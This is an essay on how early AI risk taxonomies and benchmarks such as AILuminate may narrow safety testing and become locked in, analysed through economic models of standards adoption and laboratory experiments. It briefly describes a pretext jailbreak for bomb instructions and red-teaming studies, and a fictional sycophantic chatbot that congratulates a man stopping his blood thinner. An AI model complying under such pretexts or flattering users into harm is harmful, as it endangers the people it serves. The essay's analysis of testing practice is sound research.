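# How early standardization of AI risk taxonomies shapes what safety testing looks for

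## What a risk taxonomy is and how it becomes a safety test

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways an AI system could cause harm or fail. Developers, standards bodies and governments write these lists so that testers can divide up the work, describe their findings in the same words and compare systems. A typical list for chatbots defines categories such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Testers write questions for each category, put them to the chatbot and count the bad answers.

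Agreement on one list of risks makes test results comparable. But testers may stop looking for risks the list omits, and the first list to be widely adopted may become hard to replace.

### Hazards and attacks

Engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a chatbot safety test from the nonprofit MLCommons, follows the OECD's definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. By these definitions, many risk taxonomies are lists of hazards, because they leave out probability. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy covers hazardous content in a chatbot's answers and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm.

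A hazard taxonomy sorts failures by the harm that results, while an attack taxonomy sorts them by how someone makes the system misbehave. One familiar attack is the jailbreak, an input meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, gets a refusal, and tries again while claiming to be a safety researcher. If the model now complies, the failure goes under weapons in a hazard taxonomy and under false pretexts in an attack taxonomy. If the same pretext gets the user a stranger's home address, the hazard category changes to privacy, but the attack category is still false pretexts.

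*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an official attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This scheme assumes an attacker, so it doesn't cover a model that gives wrong answers to honest questions, and Vassilev and colleagues put inaccuracy and similar flaws outside their scope. The choice of how to classify risks therefore excludes some failures before anyone chooses the individual entries.

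### Benchmarks, red teaming and standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone with access can run it again later or on another system. In red teaming, people or programs actively search for failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations that red teaming is good at exploring novel risks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, similarly says that red teaming can help define new harms, whereas benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined.

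Red teamers can work from a list too, so that contrast is a bit too clean. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes an exercise at a security conference where the organisers told testers to provoke misbehaviour in six categories from an existing risk typology, and then to judge how useful the typology had been. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from little more than a request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk area with its own subcategories. Only testing under the loosest instructions is open-ended, meaning that it does not fix in advance which kinds of failure count as findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety plans, gave NVIDIA's plan 10% for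 how it used red-teaming results, because the plan included only risks specified beforehand.

A standard is a shared specification that many parties follow. International standards bodies such as ISO and IEC issue formal standards. MLCommons takes its description of jailbreaking from a forthcoming update to one of these, ISO/IEC 22989. Other standards spread through use. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse datasets for red teaming. Ten reused existing datasets, and one chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with those papers. If enough researchers choose a dataset for this reason, the dataset and its harm categories become a standard.

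Some lists fall between the two kinds. MLCommons calls its benchmarks "consensus-driven and thus industry-standard", but it is an association open to engineers from any organization and has no official mandate. NIST is a government agency, but its attack taxonomy is voluntary, though Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform later standards.

### One chatbot, from category to contract

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions from the public, and a city council is thinking of buying it. The example is fictional, but every step up to the published grade has a real counterpart in AILuminate.

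The council relies on a test with three hazard categories: weapons, self-harm and privacy. The chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, and this fault fits none of the categories. When a man writes that he feels well again and plans to stop taking his blood thinner, the chatbot congratulates him.

Sycophancy has no category in the taxonomy, so nobody is responsible for it. A catch-all category for "all other problems" would at least include it, but the label would give little guidance to whoever had to write the test questions.

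In AILuminate, a tester could not file the blood-thinner answer under self-harm, the nearest category. The written definition prohibits answers that encourage intentional self-harm but expressly permits encouraging acts with another aim, such as smoking, and the man does not want to hurt himself. A tight definition helps different judges reach the same verdict, but here it also excludes a faulty answer.

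The test's makers order 1,000 prompts per category from outside suppliers, as MLCommons did. The contract requires the suppliers to cover weapons, self-harm and privacy evenly, so nobody orders a prompt about medication. The test might also miss a fault that appears only in a long conversation, because the first version of AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time.

Some of the self-harm prompts may bring out the sycophancy by accident, and a judge then has to mark the answer. Ghosh and colleagues instruct human annotators to follow the written policy strictly, whatever their own views, so that the marking is consistent. An answer counts as a violation if it breaks the rules of any listed category, even one the prompt didn't belong to, and as acceptable otherwise. AI models do most of the marking in AILuminate, but MLCommons trained some of them on human verdicts under that same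 policy, so they don't add a separate check for unlisted faults.

AILuminate has a category for medical and other specialised advice, which the council's shorter list lacks. Under that category, the chatbot's congratulations would fail the test if they came without a disclaimer. They would normally pass if the chatbot added that the man should consult a doctor, because judges of specialised advice look for a disclaimer and do not check accuracy.

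**The grade.** AILuminate's score *S* is the percentage of answers that violate the policy:

*S* = (violating answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

MLCommons divides this score by that of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, from 1.5 up to 3 is Fair, and 3 or more is Poor. Excellent requires a score of 0.1% or lower, whatever the reference. If the judges find 30 violations in the council's 3,000 answers and the reference system scores 1.2%, the chatbot's score is 1.0%, its ratio is 0.83, and its grade is Good.

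Suppose that 40 of the other answers were harmful in the same way as the blood-thinner answer, but the test counted them as passes. If the rule had counted them as harmful, the score would have been 70 out of 3,000, or 2.3%. If the reference system had given no such answers, the ratio would have been about 1.9 and the grade Fair.

**The purchasing condition or the law.** The council's tender requires a grade of Good or better, and the chatbot qualifies. Ghosh and colleagues have a close use in mind, as they want a single top-level grade to help non-technical people decide whether to buy, release or permit a system. A legislature could go further and write the list into law. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management for advanced AI is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements,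 and the EU has a non-binding Code of Practice that major developers have signed. A condition like the council's gives the developer a commercial reason to fix bad answers about weapons, but no reason to fix the chatbot's sycophancy.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out bias, inaccurate medical advice, environmental impact and expert attackers, among other things. They want their reports to convey the limits along with the grade, but many buyers may not read past the grade.

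### Narrowing and lock-in

Narrowing is the claim that a list makes testers search less for failures that are not on it than they would without the list. In the council's case, narrowing would mean that testers who might otherwise have found the sycophancy spent their hours on weapons, self-harm and privacy.

Lock-in is the claim that the first widely used list persists after a better one is available, because switching takes a lot of work or is hard to coordinate. If a rival list appeared with a fourth category for sycophancy, the council's tender would still specify the old grade, the developer would have three years of scores on the old test, and the suppliers would have thousands of prompts written for it. They would all keep using the old list, even though they would be better off switching together.

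Narrowing and lock-in can each happen without the other. If the industry replaced its list every January without any trouble, but testers looked only for that year's entries, there would be narrowing without lock-in. There would be lock-in without narrowing if the industry kept the three-category list for twenty years despite better ones, while every developer also set aside two weeks for open-ended testing and found as many unlisted failures as it would have with no list. Grades based on the old list would then mean less and less, even though the list hadn't caused testers to miss any failures.

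Both worries are most serious for a list that comes early, meaning that its makers settle it before anyone knows the main ways in which the systems fail. Today's lists for chatbots probably count as early. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and two of the datasets that researchers now reuse, AdvBench and HarmBench, date from 2023 and 2024. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that red teaming of language models had existed for only about a year and a half. Still, nobody can be sure that a list is early when it is made, because it takes years of use to learn which failures matter most. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

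### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence for narrowing would come from an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign testers to work with or without a list, give both groups the same system and the same amount of time, and count the unlisted failures each group found. Narrowing would be supported if the group with the list found fewer, but not if it found as many, or more because the list saved time on the obvious problems.

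Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for instructions for making the poison ricin. Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded under the broadest instructions, 16.1% under the middle ones and 17.3% under the most detailed, but the pattern varied with the kind of harm. The success rate for harms to people's autonomy fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the instructions became more specific, while for psychological harm the most detailed version had the highest rate, at 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery."

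This is good evidence that instructions change what an exercise finds, but weaker evidence that they narrow the search. No human testers took part, and the study measured whether attacks succeeded, not how many failures fell outside the instructions. Part of the drop also has another explanation. On one heavily guarded model, success in the physical-harm category fell from 13.9% with the broadest instructions to 5.3% with the most detailed. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to refusals triggered by the explicit mention of dangers like ricin. The attacker may have searched just as widely but been refused more often.

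Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues support the claim that setting risk categories early narrows what testing looks for, but they don't settle it. One interviewee fixed 22 categories before testing began. Another collected real conversations with a chatbot, then sorted the problems into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think that categories fixed beforehand may miss unexpected harms, and that categories drawn up afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement. This is plausible, but the two projects used different data and nobody compared what they found.

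Showing lock-in takes a different kind of evidence, mostly historical. It requires showing that a better list existed, judged by criteria chosen before looking at who adopted which list, that users stayed with the old one, and that they stayed because switching was expensive or difficult. Evidence that users switched quickly, or that they kept the old list because it suited them better, would count against the claim. Revision by the list's owner is harder to classify. MLCommons has a group working on a test for bias, and if owners can add missing categories to an existing list, users get a better one without having to coordinate a move. The interviews offer evidence on both sides. The wish to stay comparable with earlier papers is the kind of obstacle to switching that lock-in requires, and people who reused a dataset rarely challenged its definitions of harm. But one researcher deleted 100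 copyright prompts from HarmBench after disagreeing with their labels. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, so the interviews provide little evidence about large companies.

A gap in testing proves neither claim by itself. Testers may skip a failure because it is hard to measure, because no dataset exists, or because regulators and newspapers are worried about something else. Kennedy and colleagues also report the criticism that in-house red teams favour developers' harm categories over those that users would name. Any of these could produce the same gap without a standard. For example, AILuminate's first version leaves out long conversations, and 19 of the 22 interviewees also worked mainly on single prompts. Single prompts take less work to write and mark, which is enough to explain both choices without blaming the benchmark. To show that a standard caused a gap, a study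 would have to find that testers covered the failure before they adopted the standard and stopped afterwards, or that similar testers who never adopted it cover the failure now.

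## Economic models of how a standard spreads and persists

In the 1980s economists began building small mathematical models of why people settle on one technology or standard, and why they might keep it after a better one comes along. Most of these models rely on network effects, which means that each user of a standard gains when others use it too, as a language becomes more useful when more people speak it. Switching costs also matter, since a user who changes may have to buy new equipment or learn new habits. In their survey of this work, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out that when people choose one after another, the early choices constrain the later ones and create "collective switching costs".

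The economists mostly had typewriters, railways and video recorders in mind. Their models apply to risk taxonomies only as far as their assumptions do.

### Arthur's model

Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else uses it too, and the deciding event may be as small as a dog running into the road. Arthur then built a model of this process, and most economists know the model from the 1989 journal version.

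Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, so they can't wait. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the adopters are R-types, who start with a preference for A, and half are S-types, who start with a preference for B. Nobody can predict whether the next arrival will be an R or an S. The payoffs depend on how many people have already adopted each technology, nA and nB:

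| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are the benefits each type would get from a technology that nobody else had adopted, while r and s are how much each earlier adopter adds to those benefits. If r and s are above zero, the technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more useful as more people adopt them.

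An S-type chooses A, against its own taste, once aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB. Rearranging this gives the condition for lock-in to A:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) ÷ s

The matching condition for B is nB − nA > (aR − bR) ÷ r. Once A's lead passes its threshold, every newcomer chooses A, which widens the lead and gives later S-types even less reason to choose B.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert works through the model with figures adapted from Arthur's:

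| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the technology a type prefers | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff from the other technology | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Adopters initially value their preferred technology 2 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters (2 ÷ 0.1), everyone chooses it. For example, if A has 80 adopters and B has 59, an S-type, who initially prefers B, gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and so chooses A.

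Until then, A's lead rises by one with each R-type and falls by one with each S-type, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. If adopters keep arriving, the lead is certain to cross one of the two thresholds eventually. With Puffert's figures this takes a little over 400 adoptions on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. In general, A wins with probability

s(aR − bR) ÷ [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

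which favours the technology whose natural supporters are harder to lure away.

None of this happens without increasing returns. If earlier adopters don't affect how attractive a technology is, each type keeps choosing its favourite and the market splits roughly in half. If they make it less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, newcomers tend to choose whichever technology is behind. Under increasing returns, small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A leads by 60 in Puffert's example, even an S-type gets 4 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 3 for choosing B doesn't change its choice.

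Increasing returns don't guarantee lock-in. Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from adoption level off, for instance because engineers have little left to learn.

### When everyone picks the worse technology

In that example R-types and S-types disagree about which technology is better, so lock-in disappoints some of them but doesn't leave everyone worse off. Arthur's 1989 article has a second example in which all adopters have the same tastes, and Puffert reproduces it:

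| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

Suppose standard A gives each new adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.1*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of that standard, and standard B gives 4 + 0.3*n*. The first adopter chooses A, which gives 10, over B, which gives 4. Each adoption of A widens the gap, so everyone after that also chooses A, and B never gets its first user. Yet B would have been as good as A if each had 30 earlier adopters, and better with more than 30. A hundred adopters therefore get a total of 1,495 from A, when they could have had 1,885 from B.

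This result does not depend on luck. Each adopter chooses sensibly, but none has a reason to accept a low payoff so that later adopters can have a high one. In the same way, testers might adopt a short risk list they can use right away over a more thorough one that becomes useful only after many teams have written tests for it.

### Moving together

In Arthur's model, adopters never reconsider their choice. In Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 model, people already share an old standard and can move to a new one, and whether they do depends on what they know about each other.

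Suppose two AI developers use the same old risk list, which is worth 5 to each of them. A new list would be worth 8 to each if both used it, and a developer alone on either list gets 2. (The figures are invented.) The developers decide in turn. If the first switches, the second gets 8 by following or 2 by staying, so it follows. The first developer can foresee this, so it switches to get 8 instead of 5. With more developers, the same reasoning applies, working backwards from the last to the first. So when all developers have the same preferences and complete information, the old standard can't trap them. Farrell and Klemperer caution that this result depends on trusting long chains of such reasoning.

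The trap appears when the developers don't know each other's preferences. *The Economics of Networks*, another survey, describes a version with two periods. The most eager users switch in the first period, and the most reluctant never switch. Those in between switch in the second period, but only if somebody else has already switched. If everyone is in between, nobody goes first. In the example above, a developer who thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will follow expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 from moving, which is less than the 5 from staying, so it stays. The other may reason the same way, although each would have followed if the other had moved first. Economists call this excess inertia, when people keep an old standard even though everyone would gain by moving together. The survey lists several ways to reduce it, including talking to each other, signing contracts, meeting in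 committees and offering low introductory prices.

Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model adds an installed base, the existing users of a standard with their tools, data and training. These users can't all switch at once, so the transition is gradual, and the first people to adopt the new standard have hardly anyone to be compatible with. They bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, which can be enough to prevent a worthwhile change.

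The same model allows the opposite mistake, excess momentum. New users may adopt the new standard because it suits them, leaving old users stranded on a network that has stopped growing. If the old users lose more than the new ones gain, the switch is a net loss. Clements (2004), in *Inefficient Standard Adoption*, attributes both errors to each generation of users ignoring how its choice affects the generations before and after it.

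Excess momentum deserves more attention from people who worry about AI risk lists. If every research group switched to each new benchmark, a city council with three years of scores on the old one would have no new scores to compare them with, and could no longer tell whether the chatbots on offer were getting safer.

### Could anyone have avoided it?

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. In the 1980s Paul David, who developed the idea alongside Arthur, gave three conditions for it, which Puffert summarises. The parts of a system have to fit together, as railway wheels must fit the track. A common technique has to become more valuable or cheaper with use. Investments in equipment or in people's skills have to be hard to reverse. Durable equipment alone delays change only until it wears out. The delay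 lasts longer when parts have to fit together, because people replace one part at a time and each new part has to match the old ones.

Risk taxonomies plausibly meet all three conditions. Test prompts, automatic judges and purchasing contracts all refer to the same categories, which annotators have learned to apply. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens the information channels and codes that organisations depend on to durable capital, and a taxonomy is such a code.

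David also argued that lock-in can happen too quickly, before anyone knows how beneficial each path would be. This part of the theory is the most relevant to an early risk list, but his critics have a good reply to it.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like a childhood decision to part one's hair on the left. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have foreseen this. In the third, people failed to take a better option that they knew about or could have learned about, even though its benefit would have exceeded the cost of reaching it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market failure, and they say nobody has documented a convincing case of it.

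They also object to the second payoff table. If all users of a technology share the same payoff, and everyone knows the figures and expects more than 30 adopters, they will choose B from the start. If each adopter instead keeps the payoff from the day they joined, everyone would rather let others go first, so somebody has to reward the early adopters whichever technology wins. An owner of B could do this by selling below cost at first and charging more later.

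By the table's figures, subsidizing B's early adopters could be cheap. If A has no users yet and its owner does nothing, the owner of B has to offer the first adopter slightly more than 6 and the eleventh slightly more than 3. By the twenty-first, B's payoff matches A's and the subsidy can stop. The subsidies total about 63, for a gain of 390 across 100 adopters.

Puffert answers that Arthur and David were describing cases where people lack this foresight. Adopters and suppliers may both wrongly believe that A will continue to yield higher payoffs, and then nobody has a reason to subsidise B. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that the third degree is incoherent because it requires people to know that they would all gain from a change, even after covering every cost of arranging it, and still not make it. Rational people would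 seldom stay in such a situation, so the definition makes serious path dependence rare before anyone has looked at the evidence. David defines lock-in more weakly, as a stable state, good or bad, that a system leaves only after an outside shock.

A harder problem for Liebowitz and Margolis is that their test depends on when the costs are counted. Suppose that nobody sponsored B and 50 people have already adopted A. The next 100 adopters would get 1,995 from A but only 1,885 from B, which would start with no adopters. Nobody should now pay to move them to B, and by Liebowitz and Margolis's test there is no failure left to correct. But if all 150 adopters had chosen B from the beginning, they would have received 3,953 in total instead of 2,618. David argues that economists who advise companies and governments should care about losses like this, which people could have avoided earlier even if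 fixing them is no longer worthwhile. His example is the old software that companies had to patch before the year 2000. The repairs looked like productive investment, but part of the spending was the delayed cost of an earlier choice of data format.

This dispute is partly about words. The two sides largely agree that people can end up with a standard they regret if they choose before they know enough. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and say that markets did as well as anyone could expect. An early risk list that omits an important hazard because nobody had yet seen it would also fall into this category. Its makers may not be to blame, but the public is still exposed to the hazard if testers keep using the list after the hazard becomes known.

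### How well risk lists fit the models

Risk lists have network effects. A chatbot's score is more useful to a buyer if rival chatbots have scores on the same test, which is why one dataset user interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stuck with what earlier papers had used. An indirect effect arises because suppliers write prompts and build automatic judges for the lists with the most users. A law or tender that names a list can spread it more abruptly, by bringing in every developer who wants to sell in that market.

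The strength of these effects matters a great deal because there may be only a few dozen organisations whose choice of list counts. With Puffert's figures and 30 adopters, the chance that either technology ever gains the required lead of more than 20 is below one in a thousand. If each earlier adopter added 1 to the payoff instead of 0.1, a lead of three would be enough, and 30 adopters would almost always produce one. Nobody seems to have measured where risk lists fall between these cases. The gain from comparability probably levels off once the main competitors have reported scores, which by Arthur's reasoning leaves room for more than one list.

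A standard could win sooner if people expect it to. In Arthur's model, payoffs depend only on past adoptions, but he notes that people choosing a standard also care about what others will choose in future. Beliefs about which standard will win can then become self-fulfilling, "even if founded on very little". Vassilev and colleagues, for example, intend NIST's attack taxonomy to inform later standards. A developer that expects this to happen has a reason to organise its tests around NIST's categories now, and each developer that does makes the expectation more reasonable.

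Arthur's adopters each choose one technology and keep it, but an AI developer can run the same model through two benchmarks, or label the same prompts under two sets of categories. In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber (2008) regards such compatibility as a major reason lock-in is rare, because firms in network industries have an incentive to supply converters between rival standards. For risk taxonomies, the equivalent is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Running and scoring a second test still costs money, but far less than building a second railway.

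In Arthur's model, each technology's design is fixed at adoption, but the owner of a risk list can add a category later by editing a document. This is probably the best objection to treating a taxonomy like a railway gauge.

In the council's example, though, the edit lowered an unchanged chatbot's grade because its sycophantic answers now counted as failures. A new category therefore prevents anyone from comparing this year's scores with last year's unless somebody reruns the old systems. It can also lead a developer to lose a contract. Developers with good grades have a reason to resist such a change, and those who help write the list may be able to delay it. The models thus give more support to lock-in to a particular owner's list and grading scheme than to lock-in to the list's exact contents, which can change while the installed base stays in place.

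Subsidising early users works less well as a remedy for lock-in when anyone may use a list for free, because the list's owner can't recover the money later. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) rejected claims of harmful lock-in only for private markets, and wrote that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." A government or a foundation could still pay for tests based on a better list without expecting a profit. David similarly complains that his critics ignore the difference between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need public authority.

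Coordination looks easier for the leading AI developers. Spulber argues that a small group can bargain its way to a better standard, and these developers are few and already meet in the Frontier Model Forum. Farrell and Saloner's 1985 result suggests that if they all knew their shared list lacked an important category, they could fix the list by talking to each other.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect somebody to profit by correcting a known mistake. That is reasonable for technologies such as keyboards and video recorders, because users usually notice when the typing is slow or the cassette runs out before the end of the film. But an organisation that uses an incomplete risk list sees good grades. It may learn of the omission only after an incident, which may harm members of the public who had no say in choosing the list. The expectation is weaker where the mistake is hard to see and the people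 who choose the standard don't bear most of the harm.

### Test budgets that follow past findings

These models cover what people adopt, but not how a testing team's findings can then affect its budget for the next year. Suppose testers find 40 failures involving weapons but few involving sycophancy, which they tested for only a few days. They can use the weapons findings to show their managers why weapons need more time, but they have no similar evidence for sycophancy, so they get fewer days to look for it the next year.

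The closest published model is Robin Cowan's from 1991, as summarised by Liebowitz and Margolis. In this model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits, so people can settle on the worse of two technologies because they have hardly tried the better one. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a planner who took account of the value of experiments might avoid this. A head of testing could be that planner, but would have to bear in mind that a low count of failures may mean either that a failure is rare or that few people looked for it.

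To see how the loop could work, suppose a team has 100 testing days a year to divide between failures on its list and failures not on it, and that the two kinds are equally common and equally easy to find. In the first year, because of the list, the team spends 80 days on listed failures and 20 on everything else. Each year after that, the team divides its days in proportion to the previous year's findings.

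If the testers find one failure every two days, whatever they look for, they find 40 listed and 10 unlisted failures in the first year. The next year's split is again 80 to 20 and stays there indefinitely, although nothing about the failures justifies it.

Suppose instead that testers improve with practice, so that 80 days on one kind of failure yield 0.8 findings a day and 20 days yield only 0.2 a day. They then find 64 listed failures and 4 unlisted ones, and listed failures get 94 days in the second year. If instead the easy failures run out, so that finding twice as many takes four times as many days, the 80 days produce only twice as many findings as the 20 days, and the split becomes more even.

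| Days spent on listed failures | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per day stay constant | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Findings per day rise with practice | 80 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Easy failures run out | 80 | 67 | 59 | 54 |

The three rows correspond to constant, increasing and diminishing returns in Arthur's model, and a real team might move from one to another. Practice probably matters most while testers are still building their tools. Later, as developers fix the obvious bad answers about weapons, testers should find fewer problems in that category and have some time for other things. So the loop doesn't always entrench the first list and may even correct it.

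The loop also doesn't require other users. It could arise at a company with a private list, so it is a possible cause of narrowing without lock-in.

All three rows assume that the team counts the failures it finds outside the listed categories. If its reporting form has boxes only for listed categories, the first year's 10 unlisted failures don't appear in the totals. Listed failures then make up all recorded findings, so the listed categories get all 100 days the next year, even if findings per day stay constant. A catch-all category on the form would prevent this, provided the testers use it and somebody reads the entries before setting the budget.

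## Laboratory markets and historical contests between standards

Economic models show that a group can get stuck on a worse standard, but not how often this happens. To find out, economists have paid students to choose between made-up products in a laboratory, and have argued over the history of real standards such as the typewriter keyboard.

### Sixty laboratory markets

*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested whether a head start can keep a worse product ahead of a better one. Subjects played in groups of four and chose between two platforms that worked like rival auction sites. Each group had two players of each type, like buyers and sellers. A player earned more when players of the opposite type chose the same platform, and usually less when the other player of the same type did, because two sellers on one site compete for the same buyers.

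Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In one version, after subtracting a fee of 2 for A and 5 for B, a player got:

| Who else is on the player's platform | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only the player of the same type | 1 | 1 |
| One player of the opposite type | 7 | 5 |
| One player of each type | 4 | 2 |
| Both players of the opposite type | 10 | 8 |
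| Everybody | 9 | 7 |

Platform A is better for the four players, since each gets 9 if they all use it and only 7 if they all use B. But once all four are on B, a player who moves to A alone drops from 7 to 1, so in theory they could stay on B for good.

Each market ran for 15 periods. In the first five, all players had to use the same platform, usually the worse one. Then the other platform opened, and players could choose between the two in each of the last ten periods.

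None of Hossain and Morgan's sixty runs ended on the inferior platform, according to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, the better platform took four periods to reach 90% of the market when it opened second and cost more. When the better platform opened first, some players tried the inferior one, but for only two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck on an inferior platform lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

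Sixty short games are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Even if the games were independent, a true failure rate of about 5% could have produced no failures in sixty. Players also lost little by trying the better platform. A player who was the only one to leave B lost 6 points in that period, but if the others followed, everyone gained 2 points in each later period, so three periods made up the loss. Few players had to switch alone. When Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment, 60–65% of players chose the better platform as soon as it opened.

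### The same market with one payoff changed

Heggedal and Helland used Hossain and Morgan's software and instructions with 108 business students in Oslo. Forty-eight of them played with the original payoffs, and the better platform won again. For the other 60, Heggedal and Helland raised a single payoff. In the version above, a player on platform B with both players of the opposite type and no competitor now got 19 instead of 8.

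This position is like a monopoly, but it shouldn't last, because the competitor, who is alone on A and earning 1, would get 7 by moving to B. B was already the best choice for a player in the lucky position, so the higher payoff doesn't change anyone's best response to the others' choices. Standard theory therefore predicts that the higher payoff will have no effect.

Changing the payoffs made a large difference. By the third and last run of each session, the better platform had about 97% of choices under the original payoffs and about 36% under the changed ones.

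Risk can't explain the failure in the version above, because a player who expects the other three to toss coins still gets slightly more on average from A (5.38) than from B (5.25). Risk may matter when the platform that is worse if everybody agrees on it is safer for a player who has no idea what the others will do. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reports one set of markets with this conflict, in which the better platform got only 50–60% of choices.

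Heggedal and Helland found that a simpler theory, that people repeat whatever has paid them well, fits better. A player who once gets 19 on B keeps going back to it, and the group never settles.

The failed markets didn't show lock-in, though. Under the changed payoffs, 27% of players switched platforms from one period to the next in the last run, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The four players rarely all ended up on the worse platform. They lost money because they couldn't agree on any platform.

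The head start mattered somewhat. With the changed payoffs, the better platform averaged 24% of choices in the last run when the worse one had opened first, and 51% when the better one had. With the original payoffs, the figures were 93% and 99%. Each average comes from only four or five markets, and the platform that opened first also differed in price, although Heggedal and Helland found no sign that price mattered.

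Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017), in *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, come closer to producing lock-in. Their subjects could keep an old payment method or adopt a new one that would have been better for the group if everyone had used it. Some groups switched and others did not, depending on the fee for accepting the new method and on what the participants happened to choose. So laboratory groups can stay with a worse standard, but only when economists make switching expensive or confusing.

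### Room for two

Hossain, Minor and Morgan also tested when two platforms can survive side by side. They designed half of their first markets to tip to one platform and half to keep both, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012). Nearly all of these markets tipped, even when the two platforms were identical. Both platforms survived only when each paid one type of player so much more than the other that this outweighed any difference in quality.

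Risk taxonomies could turn out similarly. An attack taxonomy and a hazard taxonomy can probably coexist because they serve different teams. Two hazard taxonomies for the same chatbots differ less in purpose, so they may be less likely to coexist.

### Who goes first

In Hossain and Morgan's markets all the players had the same payoff table, so they knew what the others wanted. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested the harder situation in Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, where users don't know each other's preferences. Two players start on an old platform. A computer gives each of them a private number between 0 and 10, called θ, which measures how much they like a new platform. The payoffs are:

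| | The other player stays | The other player switches |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 5 |
| Switch | θ | θ + 2 |

Either player can switch in the first stage and can't go back. A player who waits can still follow in the second stage.

Players with a number below 3 should never switch, because even if the other player also switched, they would get less than the 5 they get by staying alone. A player with a number of exactly 6 has the same expected payoff from leading as from waiting. If this player leads, the other follows if their number is above 3, which has probability 0.7, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. If this player waits, the other leads if their number is above 6, which has probability 0.4, so the expected payoff is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4. Players above 6 should therefore lead, and players between 3 and 6 should wait and then follow.

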